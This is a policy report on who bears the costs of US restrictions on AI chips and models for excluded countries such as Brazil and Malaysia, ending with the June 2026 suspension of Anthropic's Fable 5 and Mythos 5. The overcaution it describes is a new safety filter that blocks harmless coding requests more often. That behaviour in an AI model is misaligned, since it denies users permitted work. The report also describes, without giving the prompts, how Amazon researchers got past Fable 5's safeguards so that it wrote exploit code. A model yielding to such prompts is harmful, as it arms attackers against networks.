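# Who should bear the costs of unilateral AI safety restrictions on excluded countries

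## What the question is and which restrictions raise it

When a state limits who may buy AI chips or use AI models in order to reduce a danger, some of the cost falls on countries that had little to do with the danger. Brazil has been in this position since 19 November 2026, when the United States began to require a government licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The US government worried that Chinese companies, which US rules largely bar from buying these chips, would get them through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls technology exports, put Brazil on the list because its data-centre industry is growing fast and because the Chinese technology company Huawei runs cloud services there. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the United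 States does not accuse Brazil of deliberately passing chips to China.

Brazil's losses are hard to quantify. A Brazilian company that wants the chips must now apply and wait, while a US-owned competitor in the same city need not if its supplier sends monthly reports to Washington. ABES, a trade body for about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, expects costs to rise and investment in data centres to become harder, and thinks universities may suffer too. The Brazilian government replied that the rule is not a ban and set up a task force to measure its effect. Neither ABES nor the government has published an estimate, and much will depend on how quickly the bureau decides on applications.

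Suppose the rule works and makes a dangerous use of AI less likely. Brazil then bears part of the cost of reducing a risk it did not create. Does anyone owe Brazil something for bearing that cost?

### Chips, computing power and models

A unilateral restriction is a limit on AI chips, computing power or models that one state imposes on others without their agreement. The last words matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes controls on the same chips, but under a multilateral body that would weigh development needs along with safety. Its model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states agree on a common list of sensitive goods and each enforces the list at home. A country inside such a regime can bargain for something in return before it accepts a limit. (It does have to be inside. One home that the proposal suggests for the body is the G7, to which none of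 the five newly listed countries belongs.)

The most familiar restrictions are on chips. Under US rules, a data-centre chip counts as advanced if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, is 4,800 or more.

The second object is remote computing power, which a company can use by renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. For years the US government advised that such services fell outside export law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals the combined power of 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 TPP each.

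Models are the third object, and a state can restrict either a model's weights or its use over the internet. Weights are the numerical values that training produces, and whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines. Most customers never see the weights and instead send requests over the internet to a model that the developer keeps. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and never enforced, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not use over the internet. In June 2026, the government restricted use by directing the US developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models.

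### Why a few states can restrict the rest

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to keep from anyone because they are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can decline to ship. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a small number of actors dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. A country that loses its supplier cannot quickly find another or make the chips itself.

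LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at up to 95 per cent. He also cites a count of the 109 most important machine learning models, in which 101 came from the United States, Western Europe or China. These figures are two years old, but later work describes the same pattern. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, places the vast majority of companies building frontier (the most capable) models in a handful of rich countries. It borrows the terms "Compute North" for states that have AI chips under their jurisdiction and "Compute South" for those that must rent them. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey, repeats another source's figure that Africa holds less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

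The United States also claims legal authority over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip stays under US control after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server, so Brazil cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying from a third country. The United States has less control over models, since anyone can download the open-weight ones, which even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted.

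### Targets and bystanders

A target country is one whose own AI development the restricting state wants to hold back. A bystander country is not the source of the risk but falls under the restriction anyway, for instance because chips might pass through it. Both are excluded countries because both lose access. China is a clear example of a target, and Brazil of a bystander.

The legal lists do not follow the line between targets and bystanders very closely. The November 2026 rule seeks to keep large computing power from companies from Macau and from states under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes China, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and the Central African Republic in its list. The published reasons for the controls mainly concern China. The controls do not seem aimed at any Haitian AI programme, so Haiti looks like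 a bystander on the list of targets.

Other countries are a bit of both. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a large middle tier of countries could buy advanced chips only within limits. One purpose of the limits was to prevent diversion to China, which makes these countries bystanders. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, also explains that buyers in these countries would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", so the bureau meant to hold back the middle tier on frontier models as well.

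A government that ignores chip smuggling contributes to the risk and can be at fault, even if it builds no dangerous model itself. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI for India's software industry association, accepts that Washington may restrict such intermediaries if it identifies them from evidence rather than speculation. He thinks the 2025 rule failed this test because it restricted about 150 countries, including India. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly objects that tiered export rules sort countries by their alliances and place in the supply chain instead of by demonstrated risk. In Brazil's case, the stated grounds are a growing industry and the presence of a Chinese company, which indicate how exposed the country is to diversion but do not show misconduct by its government.

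### What excluded countries stand to lose

Restrictions can deprive an excluded country of the ability to develop AI, of access to it, or of both. Development means designing, training and refining models, which at the frontier takes very large clusters of chips. Access means being able to use models that somebody has already trained.

Lost or delayed investment mainly affects development. An investor who does not know when the chips will arrive may build somewhere else. More expensive computing power (compute) hurts both development and use, because training and running a model both take chips. Local firms that cannot buy chips have to rent compute, and critics cited in *LLM Harms* say that southern countries already pay premium prices to rent it. Under the November 2026 rule, US-owned cloud companies can still bring chips into Brazil without a licence. Brazilian users may therefore have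 nearly as much compute as before, while Brazilian providers lose the business of supplying it.

The most direct harm from restricting access is the loss of services. On the day it received the US government's June 2026 directive, Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Companies that had built the models into their software had to find a replacement or go without.

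A related loss is weaker cyber defence. In June the government was apparently concerned about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity work, such as finding flaws in software. But the people who defend a hospital's or a bank's network need to find the same flaws before attackers do. If they lose the best tool for this while attackers have others, their networks are less well protected. This is an inference from what the models can do, and nobody seems to have documented a case yet.

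Compliance costs arise even where access continues. Data centres that want US chips must establish who owns their customers, and Katten warn that this applies in allied countries too. *The LLM Mirage* points out, in discussing US and allied laboratories, that large firms can absorb the cost of reporting duties and secure facilities more easily than smaller ones, which often cannot absorb it at all.

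One easily overlooked cost is dependence on the restricting state. When the bureau judges licence applications for Brazil, it will consider how well Brazil's export controls work and how far Brazilian authorities cooperate with Washington. *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that a country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, barriers to other kinds of chips, and a lower standing in the whole US export-control system. Chips already installed abroad can also come under a new licence requirement if their data centre starts to serve a restricted customer. A government in this position has reason to shape its policy to suit Washington, even if every licence is granted.

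Which of these losses matters most depends on the country. Few developing countries were about to train a frontier model. LaForge observes that they worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed use", the chance that they will miss out on its benefits in farming, health and schooling. On that view, restrictions on development are tolerable as long as access stays open. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the 2025 rule in roughly this way, saying that foreigners could still use even the most advanced models over the internet. The June directive considerably weakens that defence, because access that a foreign government can end in an afternoon is a poor substitute for the ability to build one's own AI.

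### The argument for shifting the cost

The case for making others pay can be put in four steps:

1. The restriction sets the excluded country back.
2. The country did not create the risk that the restriction is supposed to reduce.
3. Others created the risk, or gain from its control.
4. So those others should bear the cost.

The first premise depends on a notion of harm, and judging harm requires a baseline to compare with the country's present situation. Brazil is worse off than it was the day before the rule. It is probably still better off than it would be if US companies had never designed the chips. And it may be better off than it would be if the danger had been left unchecked, even after bearing the cost of the restriction. People who deny that Brazil has a complaint are usually making the second or third comparison.

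The second premise is about responsibility. It suits bystanders better than targets, and innocent bystanders better than negligent ones.

The third premise contains two principles that can assign the costs to different parties. Under the contributor-pays principle, whoever created the risk pays, which suggests the states and companies at the frontier. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, whoever gains pays, whether they gain from the AI industry or from keeping it under control. Everyone, including Brazil, gains from controlling a global risk, so this principle may require Brazil to bear part of the costs it wants others to cover. Climate law has dealt with the same difficulty for decades through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all states must act but do not all owe the same.

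The conclusion follows only if compensation can be owed even for a loss imposed for good reason, which many people would deny.

Other views support a similar conclusion without relying on the whole argument. One is that the richest should pay because they can best afford it, whoever caused the risk. Another is that every country is due a share of the gains from AI, whether or not it has suffered a measurable loss, and that a state that withholds this share has no standing to impose restrictions. Unequal treatment is a separate complaint. A Brazilian firm, for example, may object less to needing a licence than to its US-owned competitor being exempt.

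### If safety is not the real reason

These arguments assume that the restriction reduces a serious risk. This is the hard case, in which the restricting state acts rightly and the excluded country still loses. The assumption is reasonable, though open to doubt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls compute a convenient point of control because advanced training needs many chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. It also warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. The restriction would then protect less and less, or would have to cover more and more hardware.

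Washington's stated reasons are only partly about safety in this sense. Most concern national security and diversion to China. The Commerce Department cited military and intelligence uses of advanced models for the November 2026 rule, according to Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). The 2025 rule has several aims. Some are to protect people everywhere. The bureau feared that AI would help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and it wanted time to develop safety measures before the strongest models spread. Other aims are to protect the United States against a rival. The bureau also declared that national security requires the country to keep its technological lead in AI, an aim that other countries have no particular reason to pay for.

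Nvidia went further and said that the 2025 rule would do nothing for US security, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Nvidia sells the chips, so its claim alone is weak evidence. But outsiders often cannot check the official reason either. The June 2026 letter, for example, gave Anthropic no details of the security concern behind it.

What Brazil can claim depends on the motive for the restriction. If the restriction protects everyone, Brazil shares in the protection, and the dispute is over how to divide a cost worth bearing. If it mainly protects the United States, Brazil is bearing a cost for another country's security and has a stronger claim to compensation. If the purpose is to preserve an American lead in the market, the claim is stronger still, and Brazil could also fairly ask for the restriction to end.

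## What chip restrictions have cost countries in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the US government dropped it before anyone had to comply. The rule of November 2026 names far fewer countries and is in force. There is little hard evidence of what either rule has cost, because the Diffusion Rule probably never stopped a shipment and the 2026 rule is too recent for its effects to appear in investment or trade figures.

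### How the AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips

The rule required a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The bottom tier was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, for which the existing near-ban continued. Every other country was in the middle tier.

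When choosing top-tier countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for government measures against chip diversion and companies likely to use advanced AI in ways that serve US and allied security. The top tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, as well as Switzerland and India. The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so a Polish company could not have used it even for a data centre in Germany.

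For a middle-tier country, the bureau would normally have approved licences up to a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027 and refused any beyond that. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the cap as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time. The table converts the other limits at the same rate.

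| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved middle-tier company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
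| Compute that a data centre may provide to restricted companies without a licence (November 2026 rule) | 12 million | 760 |

Because the bureau set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. A chip twice as powerful as the H100 would have used twice as much of the allowance.

A middle-tier country could still have ended up with far more than 50,000 chips, because several kinds of sale did not count towards the cap. Orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence, and that is a lot for a university or a hospital. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors, which would probably have been awkward for small buyers who use a local reseller. A data-centre company from the middle tier could also apply for approved status. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)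 confirms that an approved company would have had its own allocation, separate from its country's. To qualify, it would have had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security and disclose any business with government or military bodies in embargoed countries.

The bureau set these company allocations about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. If its forecasts were right, an approved Indian company could at best have trained a model comparable to the leading models of a year earlier.

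Large cloud companies from the top tier could instead obtain a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere, provided that they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, without using any of Malaysia's own cap. A middle-tier country would therefore have found it easier to host American data centres than to build large ones of its own.

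The control on model weights worked similarly. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, unless an open-weight model at least as capable was already available. The bureau would normally have refused a licence outside the top tier. A US company could have kept such a model on its own servers in Warsaw, under strict security, and sold access to Polish banks, but a Polish company could not normally have held the weights. The control also applied to models that foreign developers trained on chips under US jurisdiction, so an Indian laboratory that trained such a model on those chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Kenya.

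### Would the cap have held anyone back?

Companies and governments usually describe data centres by their power supply, so comparing them with the cap requires converting chips to megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a reasonable guess is 1,400 watts including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts.

Some national plans would have fitted easily under the cap. In January 2025 the Indian government announced that its national AI programme would offer researchers and start-ups about 18,700 GPUs. Private Indian companies would have drawn on the same allowance, however. The Singaporean telecoms company Singtel runs an AI platform for domestic users, mainly public bodies and research agencies. According to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*, the platform's full capacity is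 6 megawatts, enough for perhaps 4,300 H100s.

Plans to sell computing power abroad require far more electricity than 50,000 H100 chips would use. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) puts Malaysia's planned data centres with a secured electricity supply at 12.3 gigawatts, about 175 times what those chips would need. Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* puts Thailand's computing load at 3.4 gigawatts, nearly 50 times what the chips would need.

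These ratios exaggerate how tight the cap would have been. The figures date from 2026, when developers had known for months that Washington would not enforce the cap. Many of the buildings are for ordinary cloud services such as social media and online shopping, which need few advanced chips. US cloud companies, which had a separate limit, account for much of the Malaysian demand. Even so, the gap is so wide that the cap would very likely have stopped some locally owned AI data centres in Malaysia. It would have mattered much less to a country that wanted chips for its own hospitals, universities and ministries.

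The White House argued that the rule's cap left enough chips for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, so it offered them approved status. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. If the rule had covered only a few known transit countries, smugglers could have moved to others.

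The bureau also claimed that a published three-year schedule would give industry predictability. This claim has some merit for the Gulf states. In October 2023 the bureau had extended its chip controls to a group of countries that includes most of them, so their alternative to the cap was a licensing system without a published quantity. But the schedule ended in 2027 and the bureau planned to review later allocations every year, which would have given little certainty to someone financing a data centre over fifteen years.

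### Dropped in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff to ignore it. A US agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, so the announcement did not rescind the rule, though it is usually said to have done so.

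The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the episode a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. Commerce confirmed that it had only begun to repeal the rule. In one published version of its announcement, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. A draft meant to remove parts of the rule had reached the White House for review in February 2026, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) noted.

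The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, as part of the new chip rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau removed most of the 2025 rule, including the control on model weights, but kept worldwide US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exemption for chip manufacturing.

For eighteen months, then, middle-tier buyers could obtain chips under a policy of not enforcing the caps, which remained law. Another law firm, Pillsbury, observed that companies had to judge the legal risk themselves. Some may have delayed orders or moved projects to a top-tier country, first because they expected the caps and later because they did not know what would replace them. Nobody seems to have published a count of such decisions.

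The political reaction is easier to document. Morrison Foerster mentions protests by industry and by US partners and allies before the May announcement. The European Commission had objected to the rule on the day it came out, because it divided the single market. That was the main grievance on behalf of Poland, whose companies compete directly with German and French ones. Switzerland had the same cap but did not have the Commission to argue on its behalf. In India's case, Raj Shekhar complained about restriction without evidence, and the default cap also created a problem of scale because it did not vary with population. It came to one H100 for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 28,000 in India. None of this is a measured economic loss in any of the three countries.

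In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry was still saying that AI servers were not controlled goods and that data centres could lease computing power to anyone, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). In July the ministry introduced a permit requirement for anyone moving advanced US chips out of the country or through it. Bernama's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported that the Malaysian investment bank MIDF expected no effect on local data centres and hoped the permit would "placate the US" in talks about whatever replaced the caps. The permit may have been sensible policy anyway, but if the ministry shared MIDF's hope, Malaysia changed its own law because it depended on Washington, with no assurance of anything in return.

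The Gulf states were able to bargain. On 15 May 2025, the day the caps would have started to apply, the US and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 1,400 watts per chip, that is enough power for about seventy times as many chips as the default country cap would have allowed. The United Arab Emirates had capital and energy to offer, and a poorer middle-tier country seems very unlikely to get such terms. The rule's effect on the Emirates is also hard to estimate, because the threat of a cap may have made Abu Dhabi more willing to accept American conditions for the agreement.

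### What the November 2026 rule changed

The new rule has no national caps. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from remotely using chips they are barred from importing. Data centres in South-east Asia had been renting such chips to Chinese AI developers.

Besides the licences for Brazil and the four South-east Asian countries, the rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the one to which most Gulf states have long belonged. Its threshold for data centres with restricted customers is low, at 12 million TPP, which corresponds to about 760 H100s, or one megawatt at the rate used above. Morrison Foerster add that sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings.

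The licence requirement applied immediately to new shipments to Malaysian-owned companies, apart from a short grace period for some goods already on their way. According to Morrison Foerster, the 90-day deadline is for data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold and want to continue. The Rakyat Post confused the two when it reported that Malaysian operators have 90 days to obtain a licence.

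The new rule may be harsher on small buyers than the 2025 rule, which would have let a Malaysian university buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That exemption seems to have ended with the rest of the 2025 rule, so the university would now have to apply for a licence. A large Malaysian company, however, no longer faces a fixed ceiling, and the bureau could in principle approve all of the company's requests.

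The bureau has had little chance to approve anything so far. The Rakyat Post reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to halt deliveries of AI servers to Malaysian buyers, and that regional cloud executives had complained that Washington had not explained how to apply. The Malaysian government insisted that investment remained on track because the big US cloud companies were exempt. Total investment may hold up even while Malaysian-owned operators wait for their servers.

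### The fall in Malaysian shares

The rule went on public display in Washington on 16 November. The next day, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, fell nearly 20 per cent, and shares in YTL Power, a power and data-centre company, fell nearly 10 per cent, Latiff and Kok reported.

Other news that week makes it hard to isolate the American rule's effect on AI shares. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Malaysian officials were checking whether its local subsidiary had re-exported servers unlawfully. Malaysia's trade minister had also just promised a law requiring data centres to disclose how many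 chips they import. Investors therefore had reason to expect closer scrutiny of the whole industry before they saw the American rule.

Outside the five countries, shares in several Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers of data-centre parts also fell by more than 5 per cent that day, although Japan and Taiwan faced no new licence requirement. Investors probably feared weaker demand for data centres across the region. That fear may also explain some of the Malaysian fall. Some may instead reflect the loss of Chinese tenants, which threatens operators whether or not their country is on the list.

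Still, the rule probably explains a good part of the fall. The large drop came when news of the rule arrived, five days after Huang's resignation. A general panic about Nvidia would also have done more damage to companies with little exposure to Chinese AI customers. Singtel closed 2.5 per cent higher after explaining that its GPU business serves only Singapore, while Singapore's listed data-centre property trusts lost between 0.5 and 2.2 per cent. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which stands to gain if Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips, rose 7 per cent.

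YTL Power fell by another 10.4 per cent on 26 November, while the main Malaysian index rose by more than 1.2 per cent, so a general fall in the market does not explain the drop. But the drop may not be due to the rule alone, because the news that day was Nvidia's halt to shipments, and a company in the middle of a diversion scandal may be more cautious than the law requires. Two days earlier, Washington had also put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist.

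Share prices would be a poor measure of Malaysia's loss even if the rule caused the whole fall, because they reflect what investors expect individual companies to earn, and a fall in one company's prospects can be another's gain. The Business Times reported that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expected demand for data centres to stay strong but to shift towards US customers and operators without Chinese links. They saw little effect on the builders they follow, which work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If a US-owned data centre replaces a Malaysian-owned one, the construction workers and the electricity company are still paid, but Malaysia loses the operator's profits and some control over who may use the machines. The loss is larger if the customer was Chinese and no one replaces it.

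### An estimate from a model of divided capital markets

A few economists have tried to estimate the cost of a divided world economy in general. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models how barriers to capital flows slow the build-up of AI capital, the equipment and systems that AI depends on. It estimates that moderate fragmentation, which roughly matches conditions since 2022, causes a welfare loss equal to 0.42 to 1.02 per cent of lifetime consumption. For a household that spends $10,000 a year, this is equivalent to losing $42 to $102 every year.

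This is large by the standards of such models. The economist Robert Lucas calculated in 1987 that eliminating business cycles would be worth only about 0.05 per cent of consumption. Recessions end, and people can partly insure themselves against them, whereas fragmentation in the model permanently slows the growth of AI capital, and so of productivity.

The loss also grows faster than fragmentation does. Moving from moderate to extreme fragmentation multiplies the loss by 5.3 in the baseline case. One cause is that borrowers in the model must offer collateral, which limits how much they can borrow. This limit keeps them from borrowing as much as they want in about 8 per cent of quarters under moderate fragmentation and about half under extreme fragmentation. The other cause is that less AI capital lowers productivity, which in turn further reduces future AI capital.

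The model's results depend heavily on how easily AI capital can replace other inputs to production. Research on older information technology suggests that this is fairly hard, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.65. The economist Daron Acemoglu's view that most current uses of AI bring only modest gains points to a value above 1. The model's results cover both possibilities but do not show which is right.

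The estimated loss of 0.42 to 1.02 per cent is for a broad division of the world economy, of which chip controls are only one part, so it should not be read as the cost of US chip rules. The estimate does not show how much of the loss falls on Malaysia or Brazil, and it assumes that AI capital drives productivity in the way the model's equations describe. The model does give a reason to take slow losses seriously. A restriction that costs little in its first year can become expensive if it reduces investment year after year, and if restrictions accumulate, the next one may do more damage than the last.

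### How large the loss could be

The AI Diffusion Rule probably caused middle-tier countries almost no direct loss, because its caps never applied. Delayed orders and diverted investment may have added to the loss, but any estimate of how much would be a guess. The rule could have cost countries that hoped to rent out computing power much more than those that only wanted to use it.

Most of the available figures on the November 2026 rule describe the investment exposed to it. Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of all approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Both figures include projects by exempt US companies and projects that need no advanced chips. Of the 117 approved data centres, 55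 were operating in November. A property consultant in Johor, the state with most of the industry, said that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. An analyst at RHB, a Malaysian bank, expected chip orders for data centres already under construction to stay largely intact for the next six to twelve months.

The Malaysian government cannot yet say how much business is at risk because it does not know how many Chinese customers the country's data centres have. Operators never had to report this, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Some do not know themselves, because a company that rents out space and power may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips, as the analyst Royce Tan pointed out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). He said the exposure was hard to estimate but thought the risk was concentrated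 in AI data centres with many advanced chips, particularly those with Chinese customers.

The cost will depend largely on how long licences take. A Malaysian company that borrowed $100 million at 8 per cent to put up a building and then waited six months for its servers would pay $4 million in interest before it earned anything, while an exempt US-owned competitor could open on time and sign up the customers. If the bureau decides within weeks, this cost nearly disappears. If it takes a year, some companies may sell to the exempt competitor, and the loss will continue after the licences arrive.

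On present evidence, the most likely result is a small loss for most national economies and a heavy one for a few locally owned companies, especially those that built their business on Chinese demand. This estimate omits losses to the people who would have used the chips, which share prices and investment approvals don't measure. For example, if a Brazilian university gets its computing power a year late, it loses the research it could have done that year.

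## What it costs to be shut out of frontier models

While chip controls mostly affect computing power that a country does not have yet, a ban on a model can take away a service that people are already using. The clearest example so far is the directive that Anthropic received in June 2026, which was in force for less than three weeks.

### The ban of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

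Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards, leading the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. National Law Review calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

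Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The US government restored access to some American organisations first. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still negotiating with the government on 30 June over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners and its remaining American ones.

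To get the ban lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, a problem for users everywhere that continued after the ban ended.

It is doubtful whether the ban kept anything useful from attackers. Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws in the Amazon report, and several, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model anyone can download, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic benefits from this result, but the government gave it no written evidence to the contrary.

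### What foreign users lost

Dewald van Staden is the technical co-founder of Siglia, a South African start-up whose software agents build digital products for corporate clients. He told TechCentral, a South African technology site, that he had spent that Friday setting up new agents on Fable 5. On Sunday morning he found that all 275 of his agents had stopped. He called the order "a 100% embargo on top-tier AI" and compared it to rich countries hoarding vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

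TechCentral does not estimate Siglia's loss. Fable 5 had been on sale for four days, so Siglia must have used something else the week before and could probably have gone back to Opus 4.8. In that case, it would have lost some days of work and annoyed some clients. A company that had spent half a year adapting its products to one model would lose much more. National Law Review also warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model, because its owner may not know that the business depends on that model until it disappears.

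According to the article, American developers kept their access while South Africans had to make do with older models. This was wrong for Fable 5, which American developers lost at the same moment as van Staden. The unequal treatment began on 26 June with Mythos 5. Americans had lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the next ban could fall on foreigners alone, and van Staden's complaint would then be accurate. He also pointed out that a foreign programmer in an American office would have to use a weaker model than an American colleague.

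### How India and Europe reacted

In an opinion article, the Indian business newspaper Mint argued that other countries could no longer assume access to frontier AI would be politically neutral. It said that openly available models could handle ordinary business tasks, but that start-ups relying on the best foreign models were the most exposed. Because frontier models are so expensive to build, it recommended the more modest goal of ensuring that decisions made abroad cannot disable AI in hospitals, schools, government and defence.

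European governments tried to get an exemption. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomats who described talks at the G7 summit in Evian, four days after the order. Delegates talked with the US side, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a scheme that would let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use American frontier models. The diplomats expected no public statement. The matter became less urgent when the ban ended two weeks later.

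Such a scheme would have helped the countries with the most influence in Washington and left the ban in place for the rest. Siglia could have used Fable 5 only if the US government trusted either South Africa or Siglia itself. The scheme would also have weakened opposition to the ban, because the governments best placed to object would have had less reason to.

No European bank had received Mythos before the ban, and the EU was still asking for access to study it. The banks lost the prospect of using it, but only van Staden had to repair anything, having lost a working service. Whether it is worse to cut someone off than never to supply them is a moral question.

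### Defending a network without the best model

Losing access to Mythos could still be the more serious loss. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A bank without it is at a disadvantage if attackers have anything as good. Attackers could get that capability by defeating a model's safeguards, stealing its weights, working for a state with a strong model of its own, or waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

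Two British government pilot projects used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some of these may be false alarms. A government without such models may have just as many vulnerabilities and not know about them.

This loss remains even after open models catch up. Suppose American hospitals get a new model in June and an equally strong open model appears in December. The American hospitals will have had six months to repair their systems, while hospitals in the excluded country will get the tool on the same day as the criminals who want to attack them.

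The excluded country still gets some protection from the Americans' work. Countries share much of their software, so when an American company uses Mythos to fix a widely used operating system, a hospital in Nairobi can install the fix too. But American defenders have less reason to look at software that only Kenya uses, such as its tax system or a local bank's payment software, so the excluded country's greatest disadvantage is probably in these local systems.

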